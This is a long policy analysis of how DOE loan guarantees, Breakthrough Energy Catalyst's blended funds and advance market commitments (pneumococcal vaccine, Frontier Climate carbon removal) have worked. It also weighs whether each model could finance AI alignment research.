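A loss rate close to a bank's may mean that DOE chose its borrowers well, or that it lent to companies that banks would have served anyway. O'Dell Dean and Urecki, who support the programme, argue that DOE duplicates commercial lending when it accepts no more risk than a bank does. They attribute this caution to the criticism that followed Solyndra and other failures, which led staff to treat every possible default as a scandal. They propose setting an acceptable loss for the whole portfolio instead of judging the programme by single projects.

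Their comparison with banks is shaky, however. The 1.3 percent they give for commercial banks is the share of business loans with late payments at one point in time, while DOE's 2 percent is money lost over the programme's lifetime. Banks eventually collect on many late loans, so comparing the two figures understates the risk of DOE's lending.

The charge also fits some periods better than others. One in six of the early projects defaulted, so DOE was clearly taking risks that banks avoid. By 2022, however, borrowers with investment-grade ratings owed 70 percent of the outstanding money. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025) found that, for loans reserved for innovative projects, DOE checks early in its review that the technology is new but doesn't check again before it offers terms, when the technology may no longer be new. GAO recommended a second check, but DOE refused.

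None of this shows how much of the lending was additional, meaning that private lenders would not have provided it. The best evidence would be a record of which borrowers had first tried to get a commercial loan and what terms banks offered them. A funder of alignment research could ask applicants for the same information.

### The cost of market risk

Two loans with the same expected loss can carry different risks for taxpayers. If defaults come mostly in recessions, the government loses money when tax revenue is low and people need help. Private investors charge extra for this kind of risk. The official formula leaves out that extra charge because the law requires agencies to discount future payments at the Treasury's low interest rates.

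*Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (Kiska and Lucas, 2011), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), compared the official cost of a loan guarantee with its fair value, the price a private guarantor would charge. The study assumed that the government would recover 55 percent after a default, and looked at borrowers rated from A down to BB. For a $100 million loan, the official cost was $1 million to $6 million, while the fair value was $9 million to $21 million.

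The gap exists across all federal lending. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* finds that the loans and guarantees planned for that year, most of them for mortgages and students, would save the government $15.3 billion by the official formula but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. Sceptics have long wanted the energy loans counted at fair value. The Daily Signal reports that Paul Ryan, then chairman of the House Budget Committee, asked for an adjustment for market risk when the Obama administration reviewed its guarantees.

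Defenders of the official formula reply that the extra amount is the compensation investors demand for bearing risk, not money the government expects to pay out. A government that can borrow cheaply through a recession may not need the same compensation. That argument is fair for a large and varied federal portfolio, but it would be weaker for a fund that lent only to AI safety companies, because their customers and donors could all run short of money in the same AI crash.

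Kiska and Lucas also describe adverse selection. Suppose DOE guarantees two $100 million loans. The true cost of the guarantee is $4 million for the first borrower and $12 million for the second, but DOE can't tell them apart and charges each $8 million. The safe borrower declines because the fee seems too high, while the risky one accepts, and DOE loses $4 million on average. Raising the fee only drives away more safe borrowers. In 2010, Constellation Energy turned down a guarantee for a new reactor in Maryland because of the fee. An alignment researcher usually knows far more than a lender about whether a project will work, so adverse selection would be at least as bad for alignment loans.

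Recovery after a default is also hard to estimate. Kiska and Lucas expect very low recoveries if a stand-alone nuclear project fails during construction, since few buyers want a partly built reactor. An unfinished training run would probably be worth even less.

### Political pressure and redirection

Politics affected the Solyndra loan from the start. White House staff pressed budget officials to finish their review in time for Vice President Biden to announce the loan at a ceremony in September 2009. In 2011, when the company was running out of cash, DOE agreed that private investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers. DOE's inspector general later found that Solyndra had misled the government, but also that DOE staff had felt pressure to process applications quickly.

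In 2021 and 2022, Congress raised DOE's total lending authority to more than $400 billion. The loan office's staff rose from 104 in 2020 to 412 in 2024, but lending was much slower to grow. GAO found that by September 2024 the largest new programme had lent about $1.4 billion of the $250 billion Congress had allowed, all in one loan.

Lending sped up abruptly after the November 2024 election. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026) puts the Biden administration's loans and commitments at $104 billion, about $85 billion of which came after the election. The Trump administration calls this a rush. Some of it was probably just two years of applications reaching the end of a slow process, but officials also knew that a new administration would take over in January.

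A 2025 law took back more than $8 billion that Congress had provided for credit subsidy costs. It also renamed the largest programme, opened it to most kinds of energy infrastructure and extended its deadline to September 2028. In January 2026, DOE said it had cancelled or was cancelling almost $30 billion of the Biden-era total and was revising another $53 billion. It dropped about $9.5 billion of wind and solar projects in favour of natural gas and nuclear power.

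The new loans are large, and most go to established businesses. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) lists a $26.5 billion package for the electricity company Southern, about a fifth of everything the programme has issued, and a conditional $17.5 billion for the parts of ten large reactors that take years to make. In July, the department completed a $3.26 billion loan for the Texas grid (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In October, it offered Constellation up to $5 billion to get more power from existing reactors, including those at the Maryland site where the company had turned down a loan guarantee 16 years earlier.

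Congress created the programme for technologies too new for banks to finance, but it now also funds some of the oldest energy technology. The latest loan closed on 10 November. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $480 Million Loan to Expand American Energy Production* (2026) describes it as the department's first for oil and gas production. The borrower, Arena Energy, will modernise 22 platforms off Louisiana.

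The budget makes this drift more likely. EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026) calculates that the largest programme can still lend $147 billion before the deadline. The 2025 law gave the programme $1 billion for credit subsidy costs, which would cover an expected loss of about 0.7 percent if it lent the full amount. At the 8 percent in the earlier example, the $1 billion would support only $12.5 billion of loans. DOE can therefore use most of its authority only by lending to very safe borrowers or by making borrowers pay the subsidy cost.

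Only about 41 percent of the money in signed loans had reached borrowers by February 2026. Paying in instalments limited the losses on Abound and Fisker, but it also means the next administration could cancel the unpaid part, as with DOE's phased grants.

### Which alignment work could repay a loan

American law allows DOE to make these loans only if there is a reasonable prospect of repayment. Some work related to alignment research could pass that test, but the most expensive research could not.

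| Activity | Where repayment would come from | What a lender could seize | Could it repay a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid audits of AI systems | Clients' fees | Unpaid invoices | Yes, with long contracts |
| Software for testing or monitoring AI | Subscriptions | Code and customer contracts | Yes, with steady customers |
| Renting out computing power | Rent | The chips | Yes |
| A frontier-scale test of a safety method | Nothing | The trained model | No |
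| Alignment theory | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Free public tests and data | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The trained model in the fourth row might fetch a high price. But the lender would sell it to the highest bidder, and a funder who cares about safety would not want a powerful experimental model sold that way.

Even the activities that could repay a loan need a fair amount of business to do so. An audit firm that borrows $20 million over five years at 6 percent interest, for example, owes about $4.75 million a year. If it charges $500,000 per audit and keeps 30 percent after costs, it must complete 32 audits a year just to pay the lender. Few companies train frontier models, so unless the law required more audits, most of the work would have to come from the many businesses that build on those models. Debt would also make the firm less independent, because an auditor that needs 32 paying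 clients to avoid default has a strong reason not to upset any of them.

Loan guarantees for software and computing power risk backing projects that would have been financed anyway. Lenders already accept AI chips as security for loans, and a company with steady customers can often raise money from ordinary investors. A guarantee would therefore help only a company that has a working product but not yet reliable sales. It would be most useful to a firm with signed contracts but no track record, which was roughly the position of the first large solar farms.

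Cheaper loans would not persuade a leading AI company to do the unprofitable research either. The $200 million project described earlier is worth $60 million to each of five companies. If a guarantee let one of them borrow the full $200 million for ten years at 5 percent instead of 8 percent, the company would save $6 million a year, with a present value of about $46 million. Adding the $60 million benefit would still leave it $94 million short of the project's cost.

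Debt could get money to researchers sooner, if somebody else promised to repay it. A donor whose Anthropic shares are locked up until spring could guarantee a $50 million loan to a research organisation now and repay it after selling shares. Six months' interest at 6 percent would cost $1.5 million. Governments have paid for vaccines in a similar way since 2006 through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which sells bonds to investors and repays them from promised aid. The loan would bring the donation forward without making it larger, and the donor would still owe $50 million if the shares collapsed before the lock-up ended.

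## Breakthrough Energy Catalyst and the mixing of donated and commercial money

A blended fund puts in donated or public money at the start of a project to attract commercial investors, whereas a loan guarantee pays out after a project fails. Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, launched a large blended fund called Catalyst in 2021. Catalyst gave grants to first-of-a-kind plants and bought shares in them, and it stopped making new investments in February 2026.

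### How the layers work

A hypothetical plant costs $100 million and earns $5 million a year after running costs. An ordinary lender wants 7 percent interest, so loans alone could not pay for the plant, but three kinds of money together could.

| Layer | Amount | Yearly return | Place in the queue for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt | $60 million | 7% ($4.2 million) | First |
| Patient equity | $20 million | 4% ($0.8 million) | Second |
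| Grants and first-loss money | $20 million | None | Last, or never |

Patient equity means shares whose owners accept a low return and a long wait. First-loss money absorbs losses before other investors do. Its providers may get it back if the plant does well, whereas a donor never gets a grant back. For simplicity, the table covers only the yearly return and ignores repayment of the original sums.

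Now suppose the plant's financing has only two layers, $20 million of first-loss money and $80 million of commercial money, and the owners have to sell the plant. The last column shows what the commercial investors would have lost if everyone had shared the loss in proportion to the money they put in.

| Value of the plant | First-loss money loses | Commercial money loses | Commercial loss with equal sharing |
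|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $10 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| $70 million | $20 million | $10 million | $24 million |
| Nothing | $20 million | $80 million | $80 million |

The first-loss money doesn't make the plant less likely to fail. It protects commercial investors well if the plant underperforms, but not at all if the plant is worthless. A failed research project usually leaves nothing to sell, so first-loss money would rarely protect its investors.

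A grant also raises the return for investors. Corriere (2024), in *Demonstration projects unlocking Commercialization*, shows how a public grant of up to half the capital cost could lift that return from 15 to 40 percent. For example, a $100 million plant that brings in $30 million a year for five years returns about 15 percent, which is enough for a proven technology but too little for an untested one. If a grant pays $40 million of the cost, investors get the same income for $60 million, and their return rises to about 41 percent.

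### Who paid for Catalyst, and on what terms

Catalyst's first seven partners were American Airlines, ArcelorMittal, Bank of America, the BlackRock Foundation, Boston Consulting Group, General Motors and Microsoft. Microsoft gave a $100 million grant, according to Bank of America's *Breakthrough Energy Catalyst and Major Corporations Announce Partnership* (2021). BlackRock's foundation also gave $100 million, over five years. Other partners offered equity or agreed to buy what the plants produced, according to Mining Weekly's *Gates raises $1bn as corporate CEOs join race to scale clean tech*. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said "We're not doing this to make money", but American Airlines needed cleaner jet fuel and ArcelorMittal needed cheap clean energy to make steel.

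Mission Innovation, an intergovernmental energy initiative, says Catalyst's original plan was to direct $3 billion to projects over four years. Breakthrough Energy says it raised more than $1 billion, while Latitude Media's *The project finance vacuum left by the Catalyst fund's demise* puts the total at about $1.5 billion.

Breakthrough Energy (2022) set out the terms for American applicants. Recipients would not have to repay Catalyst's grants, and Catalyst would accept a return on its equity well below the market rate. It expected to hold less than 20 percent of a project and to stay out of the project's management. It would rarely put in less than $10 million. Applicants who could get all their money from commercial sources were supposed to withdraw. This is a sensible test of additionality, although it depends on applicants admitting that they don't need help.

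Applicants could also use Catalyst's money as their cost share for a federal grant. This makes a plant easier to finance but weakens the cost share as a test of whether the company believes in its proposal. If a donor gives a company $50 million of a $200 million cost share, the company risks $150 million instead of $200 million.

In Europe, Catalyst worked with the European Commission and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's public lender. The EIB could invest up to €420 million of EU money, just over half of it from the Innovation Fund. Catalyst was to match this with private investment and donations, for a total of €840 million.

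### What happened to the plants

Breakthrough Energy's *Crossing Death Valley* (2024) argues that cheap capital is plentiful, but that its owners want to see a record of millions of hours of operation before they invest, which a first plant can't offer. Catalyst's main published commitments were meant to help projects build that record.

| Project | Money promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LanzaJet: jet fuel from alcohol, Georgia | $50 million grant | Opened in January 2024 and made its first jet fuel in late 2025, about two years late |
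| Ørsted's FlagshipONE: ship fuel, Sweden | About 15% of the equity, plus grants and an EIB investment | Cancelled in August 2024 |
| Energy Dome: energy storage, Sardinia | Grant of up to €35 million, plus a €25 million EIB loan | Construction had begun by the end of 2024 |
| Rondo Energy: heat storage at three European sites | €75 million, with the EU partners | Announced in 2024 |
| Infinium: fuel from carbon dioxide, Texas | $75 million of equity | Attracted a large commercial investor in 2024 |

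Catalyst also gave $20 million towards two storage projects by the electricity company Xcel Energy. Rondo switched on a large heat battery in California in October 2025, which is separate from the three European projects.

Energy Dome is a small but actual example of a project that combined different kinds of funding. According to Breakthrough Energy, the grant went to the plant itself, while the EIB provided venture debt, a loan to a young company that ordinary banks would consider too risky. Both depended on the project first meeting certain conditions. LanzaJet combined its Catalyst grant with $50 million from Microsoft's climate fund, a smaller federal grant and money from corporate shareholders.

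Such mixtures are common. The US Department of Energy's *Learning from Case Studies* (2024) examined eight companies that had built or were building 21 plants, at costs from $10 million to over $1 billion. Many of the projects did not meet banks' requirements but still raised the money. The right financing structure depended heavily on demand. Where buyers would pay extra for a low-carbon product, developers could sign long contracts and use them to attract investors.

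FlagshipONE failed for lack of such contracts. Ørsted, a Danish energy company, decided in December 2022 to build the plant with its own money and started work in May 2023. Catalyst and the EU announced their support later that year. Ørsted said the partnership had "no impact on the construction" and was "out of choice not necessity", according to *Bill Gates-backed fund buys into Europe's largest green hydrogen-to-methanol Project*, a trade-press report reposted by Xalq Qazeti. By that account, Catalyst was offering money to a plant that would have gone ahead without it.

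Nine months later Ørsted cancelled the project because costs had risen and no shipping company would sign a long contract at a workable price. S&P Global cites industry estimates that sustainable methanol would cost at least two to five times as much as fossil methanol. Ørsted wrote off 1.5 billion Danish kroner (more than $220 million) and paid another $44 million in cancellation fees. The donors lost nothing because none of the promised support had been paid. More first-loss money would have reduced Ørsted's loss, but the fuel would still have had no buyers.

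Breakthrough Energy (2023) anticipated this problem, writing that investors in aviation fuel need purchase contracts of at least ten years, while airlines usually buy only months ahead.

### Why Catalyst stopped

By February 2026, Catalyst had supported ten companies and spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars", a spokesperson told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV. Catalyst laid off staff, including its former leader, Mario Fernandez, and had no immediate plan to raise more money. Breakthrough Energy declined to say what would happen to the unspent money. Catalyst had aimed to bring $15 billion of financing to first-of-a-kind plants and will probably fall well short.

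Breakthrough Energy hasn't explained the decision in detail. Bloomberg points to the difficulty of running donations and profit-seeking investment in one fund, and to poor returns on first plants after the American government withdrew support. The government had cancelled awards to several companies that Catalyst backed, including Heirloom, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Lara Pierpoint, who advises climate donors at the nonprofit Prime Coalition, told Latitude Media that many of them now look at the gap left by the government and Catalyst and conclude, "I can't solve this on my own".

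Unlike a single large grant, a blended fund can therefore lose several funders because one leaves. Each joined because the others did, and those who remain face a larger bill.

Catalyst's end is weak evidence of whether its plants will succeed. The Department of Energy found that first commercial plants took as long as five to seven years to develop and build, longer than Catalyst spent making investments. Other blended funds are still growing. In October 2026, the Green Climate Fund, which spends governments' climate aid, approved $140 million for a fund that aims to cut industrial emissions in southern Africa, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Climate Fund Managers secures approval for $140 million from Green Climate Fund* (2026).

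### How much money a donated dollar attracts

Blended funds often publish a leverage ratio, the amount of other money invested for each dollar they put in. The ratio is 4 to 1 for the two-layer plant above, and Catalyst's target was about 10 to 1. According to National Sustainability News' *Lessons on unlocking $7.8bn of finance*, the Global Energy Alliance, a charity for clean power in poorer countries, has given $503 million and helped "unlock" $7.8 billion, which works out to more than 15 to 1.

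Broader surveys find much less. Convergence, which keeps a database of blended deals, has reported an average of about $4 of commercial money per subsidised dollar, counting market-rate investment by government-owned development banks as commercial. *Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries* (Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen, 2019) counted only private money and found that each dollar from development banks attracted 75 cents in developing countries overall and 37 cents in the poorest ones. Development banks lend on tougher terms than donors, so these figures don't directly measure how much a donated dollar attracts. Neither survey is about first-of-a-kind plants, which are probably harder to finance than ordinary ones.

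The high ratios often include money that has only been promised. After Catalyst committed $75 million to Infinium, the investment company Brookfield announced up to $1.1 billion, a ratio of almost 15 to 1 if Brookfield invests the full amount. Brookfield's money was also for Infinium's whole business, not only the Texas plant. Breakthrough Energy says its early backing helped to attract Brookfield, which is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the money depended on it.

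Donors can also count the same commercial money twice. If two donors each give $10 million to a plant that raises $80 million commercially, each can claim a ratio of commercial to donated money of 8 to 1, although their combined ratio is 4 to 1.

The larger error is to assume that none of the commercial money would have come without the donors. Suppose donors put $20 million into each of five $100 million plants, and commercial investors supply the other $400 million. The headline ratio is 4 to 1. If investors would have built three of the plants anyway, for $300 million, the donors' $100 million brought in only $100 million more, a ratio of 1 to 1. If investors would have built four, the donors attracted nothing extra and in effect paid the full price of the fifth plant.

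Ørsted had committed its money to FlagshipONE a year before Catalyst joined. The project would still have scored well on the headline measure, because Ørsted was spending far more than Catalyst, a 15 percent shareholder.

### Safety companies with customers

A blended fund could help a safety company that has something to sell. For example, a start-up might need $20 million to build software for monitoring AI agents. If it has a 30 percent chance of becoming worth $50 million and will otherwise be worthless, its expected value is $15 million, so investors refuse. If a donor gives $8 million, investors can put in $12 million for the same expected $15 million, and some may accept.

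The donor would have to give up most of the profit. If it wanted its $8 million back after a success, investors would share $42 million instead of $50 million, and their expected value would fall to $12.6 million, barely more than they put in. First-loss money also helps little here, because the losses from a failed software company are closer to the last row of the loss table than to the first two.

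An investor in openly published research would lose money at any subsidy below 100 percent. If a donor covered $190 million of a $200 million training run, an investor who supplied the last $10 million would still lose all of it. An AI company might pay because it wanted the results, as American Airlines wanted fuel. In the earlier example, where the project is worth $60 million to each of five companies, a donor would have to pay more than $140 million before any one company gained by covering the rest alone. The project would then be heavily subsidised research, still with no role for an investor. The Alignment Project's pool has no commercial investors either, since all its partners contribute without expecting a financial return. A shared computing centre could suit blended finance better, because it can charge rent.

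Commercial investors already back some safety companies without a blended fund. In 2025 Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund, which offers young companies about $100,000 each. Companies with a product can raise much more. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. The second sum is nearly as large as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Under Catalyst's rule on commercial funding, a company that can raise this much from investors should not get donated money.

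### What investors want from safety work

Critics of this kind of funding usually object that investors steer research towards what sells, which favours work on everyday faults over work on rare catastrophes. Customers may also pay a safety company more for help in building better models than for help in making them safe. Goodfire's methods, for instance, can be used both to find faults in a model and to improve it. Such work can still be valuable, but its high capability spillover makes donors hesitate.

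OpenAI is the largest example of donated and commercial money in one organisation. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap. When Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the dispute over the computing power promised to his team.

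However, donations could never have paid for OpenAI's computing power, and the nonprofit's stake is now worth well over $100 billion. The nonprofit did far better than the Department of Energy did with Tesla because it kept a share of the company. Some early Anthropic investors also donated to AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first large funding round in 2021. If they give away their gains, that money can pay for research that will never earn anything. It would still have the weaknesses of other funding that comes from AI shares.

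Two Google DeepMind staff members make a more general case for layered funding in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind trained on a public archive that scientists had built over decades. A reader objected in a comment that the public paid for the archive while Google got the financial gains, and argued that funders must settle who will own the results before they put money in.

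A donor to an AI safety company could set that condition in the original contract, but could not impose it later with a stake of under 20 percent, like Catalyst's. The donor giving $8 million to the monitoring start-up might ask the company to publish how often its software misses dangerous behaviour and to give academic researchers free access. But published failure rates would help competitors and might frighten customers, so conditions strict enough to produce useful public research could also drive away the commercial investors.

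## Frontier Climate's advance purchases of carbon removal

Ørsted cancelled its Swedish fuel plant because no shipping company would sign a long-term contract. In an advance commitment, a donor, a government or a group of companies agrees to buy a product before it exists, which gives the supplier the customer Ørsted lacked. Frontier Climate, a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe, has bought carbon removal this way since 2022. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently.

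### How the promise works

Suppose a charity promises to buy 10 million doses of a new vaccine at $15 each. It pays nothing if nobody makes the vaccine. The contract must state how well the vaccine has to work, such as preventing 70 percent of cases for two years, and name an independent judge, such as a drug regulator.

The charity's promise has to be binding. Suppose the factory costs $80 million and each dose costs $2 to make. At $15 a dose, the company earns $130 million above its running costs, which pays for the factory. But once the factory exists, the company is better off selling at $3 than not selling, and a buyer who is free to renegotiate will offer about $3. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a company that expects it won't build the factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder model the advance commitment as a solution in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*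 (2022). OpenAI's pledge of computing power would not have solved the problem because it was unenforceable.

The University of Chicago's *Market Shaping Resources* distinguishes "push" funding, which pays for inputs, from "pull" funding, which pays for results. A research grant is push funding, so the funder loses the money if the work fails. Prizes and advance commitments are pull funding. A prize usually pays once, to the first or best entrant. An advance commitment pays for each unit, so it can reward several suppliers and keep them producing.

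This difference makes advance purchases an awkward fit for alignment research. The world needs millions of doses of a vaccine, but it needs to learn only once whether a training method works, so a promise to buy that result is effectively a prize with a well-written contract.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-studied advance commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, review its results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

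Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran it. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each got a share of the $1.5 billion that depended on how much it promised to supply. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so

share of the fund = (doses promised per year ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion

A company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn $225 million from donors, paid as a premium on its early doses. At $3.50 a dose, for example, the premium would run out after about 64 million doses, and the company would then have to keep supplying at the capped price. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the same exchange of a high initial price for a lower one later.

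Linking the money to capacity matters because, with a plain premium on every dose, a lone manufacturer could build a small factory and still eventually collect the whole fund. Building a larger factory would only get the manufacturer the money sooner.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and Gavi's suppliers were shipping more than 160 million doses a year. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly offered the vaccine at $2 a dose. At the time, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the American government was paying $137.

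### How much the commitment changed

The vaccine has saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Supporters often credit the commitment with saving them, as Frontier Climate's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* and Pinsent's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (2024) do, but Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccine would have arrived without the commitment. In 2007, a version for rich countries already existed, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. The consulting firm Dalberg evaluated the scheme in 2021 and found no evidence that it had sped up the creation of new vaccines, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Dalberg did credit it with getting manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost of each dose.

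There is better evidence that the commitment sped up delivery. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The study compared only two vaccines and was done by people who had worked on one of the schemes, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, called for further checks on the estimates. However, the vaccine cost only about $83 per year of healthy life saved, so even a small chance that the commitment sped up delivery would have justified the scheme.

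Critics also objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies stayed in when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that a donor can't know this beforehand, and that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse $2. A buyer of alignment research who took Jones's estimates of its value seriously would have a similar reason to overpay.

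### Nearly finished products and distant ones

By 2009 most of the research on the vaccine was complete, and the money was needed mainly to build factories. The original 2004 proposal for advance commitments targeted diseases such as malaria, for which the research still had to be done. Kremer and colleagues argue that the two situations need different contracts.

| | Nearly finished product | Distant product |
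|---|---|---|
| What the money must bring about | Enough production | The research itself |
| What the buyer doesn't know | The supplier's costs | Whether the idea can work |
| How well the buyer can describe the product | Well, from trial results | Poorly |
| Whom to reward | Several suppliers, for competition and steady supply | Perhaps only one, so that the first success pays enough |

A product specified long before it exists may meet the written specification and still be useless. Kremer and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a copayment, a small part of the price that the receiving country pays itself. If no country will pay even that, the donors don't waste their money. The equivalent for a safety tool would be to have an AI company pay a tenth of the price and use the tool on its own models.

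Politics tends to favour nearly finished products. Companies with such products lobby for purchase commitments, and for specifications that fit their own product and exclude their rivals'. A commitment to a distant product costs almost nothing until somebody succeeds, but the politician who arranged it may have left office by then. Kremer and colleagues propose launching commitments for nearly finished and distant products together, so that quick results from the former maintain support for the latter.

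### How Frontier Climate buys

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier Climate in 2022 with $925 million. Stripe owns it, and Nan Ransohoff, who made the $37 billion estimate of AI philanthropy, helped run it. The buyers get no financial return. They pay for carbon removal because almost nobody else does, and they hope early sales will make it cheaper. Suppliers must store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a credible path to a price below $100 a tonne.

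Most of the money goes into offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy a future product. Frontier Climate's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) shows how one works:

1. The buyer and supplier agree on a price, a quantity for each year and a draft protocol for measuring the carbon.
2. Before the contract's start date, an independent expert confirms that the planned quantities are feasible, and the buyer approves the final protocol.
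3. The supplier removes the carbon, an outside verifier checks the amount, and a public registry issues credits for it.
4. The buyer pays the agreed price for each tonne delivered.

The buyer can cancel the contract only for a few reasons, such as the supplier missing the start date, delivering too little or going bankrupt. Latitude Media reports that Hannah Bebbington, who now leads Frontier Climate, considers these limits essential because they stop buyers from backing out, which helps suppliers get loans. The supplier can pledge the contract to a lender as security. If the supplier then breaches the contract, the lender gets extra time to fix the breach before the buyer may cancel.

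Such a contract does little to help a start-up with a laboratory prototype, because few lenders would finance a plant based on it. So although Frontier Climate was designed to pay on delivery, it pays its youngest suppliers in advance. Frontier Climate's *Apply* describes the options.

| Type of payment | Usual size | When the supplier is paid | Who loses if the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
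| Research grant | $250,000 to $1.5 million | At the start and at milestones | Buyers |
| Prepurchase | $250,000 to $1.5 million | Before delivery | Buyers |
| Offtake agreement | $10 million to $50 million | On delivery | Supplier and its investors |

The first prepurchases gave six companies $2.4 million, with another $5.4 million to follow if they reached technical milestones (Frontier Climate, 2022). Stripe paid $500 to $1,800 a tonne. Frontier Climate's *AB 1305 Disclosure*, a legal notice, confirms that buyers can't get their money back if a prepaid supplier doesn't deliver. A prepurchase is therefore close to a research grant, except that it specifies how many tonnes of carbon the supplier should remove.

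Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste into deep wells, went through both stages. According to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal*, it received a prepurchase for just under 2,000 tonnes in the week it became a separate company, which helped it raise $8 million from investors. It delivered those tonnes and then won a $58.3 million offtake agreement. Its chief executive valued Frontier Climate's technical review more than the money because other investors trusted the review.

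Frontier Climate's *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that about three quarters of the companies with offtake agreements, which pay on delivery, had started with a prepurchase, which pays in advance with no guarantee of success. Yet prepurchases made up only about $10 million of the $264 million that buyers contracted in 2025, according to Frontier Climate's *Annual update 2025* (2026).

### Tonnes promised and tonnes delivered

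By October 2026, buyers had contracted $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes, according to Frontier Climate's *Progress*. That is an average of $370 a tonne, still almost four times the long-term target. The prices in the table are calculated from the announcements of the agreements with Vaulted Deep (Frontier Climate, 2024), CO280 and CREW Carbon (Frontier Climate, 2024) and NULIFE (Frontier Climate, 2025), and from Biofuels Digest's *Frontier facilitates $53M in offtake agreement for Charm Industrial’s CO2 capture* and Latitude Media's *Enhanced rock weathering a familiar risk for investors*.

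| Supplier | Method | Contract | Tonnes | Average price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Industrial | Turns plant waste into oil and buries it | $53 million | 112,000 | $473 |
| Vaulted Deep | Injects organic waste into wells | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 |
| Lithos | Spreads crushed rock on farmland | $57.1 million | 154,240 | $370 |
| NULIFE | Turns organic waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns | $44.2 million | 122,000 | $362 |
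| CO280 and CREW Carbon | Capture carbon at paper mills and in wastewater | $80 million | 296,378 | $270 |

Charm's price falls by at least 37 percent between 2024 and 2030, so the contract itself requires the supplier to get cheaper.

Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes by October 2026, or 5 percent of the total, worth about $34 million at the average price. A low figure is expected because most of the contracts run for years. Deliveries are rising fast, and more than two thirds of those tonnes arrived after November 2025.

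Suppliers are also late. Vaulted Deep expected to deliver 18,000 tonnes in 2024 but delivered 12,000. Lithos alone was due to deliver more than 77,000 tonnes by the end of 2025, but all of Frontier Climate's suppliers combined had delivered only about 28,000 by that November. Frontier Climate attributes the delays to slow verification, equipment that performed worse as it got bigger, and waits for underground storage. Under the offtake agreements, buyers don't pay for undelivered tonnes, whereas some of DOE's grant money went to carbon-capture plants that were never built.

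Some carbon removal companies have failed. Running Tide, a start-up that planned to sink plant matter in the ocean, had 25 customers, including Microsoft, Stripe and Shopify. Trellis' *Deals with Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe fail to keep carbon removal startup alive* reports that it ran out of money and closed in 2024. The Pulitzer Center's *How the Next Big Thing in Carbon Removal Sank Without a Trace* recounts that it ended up dumping thousands of tons of wood chips at sea. Buyers need to know how much carbon stays out of the air, which is harder to measure than the quantity of wood chips.

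It is hard to tell how much of the carbon removal industry's growth Frontier Climate caused. In an anonymous 2024 survey of its suppliers, 97 percent of founders said Frontier had sped up their company's progress, but founders have an incentive to praise their largest customer. Frontier was the first customer for 26 of its first 33 prepurchase companies, which is better evidence, though another buyer might have appeared later. More than 350 other companies have bought carbon removal since 2022, but nobody knows how many would have done so without Frontier.

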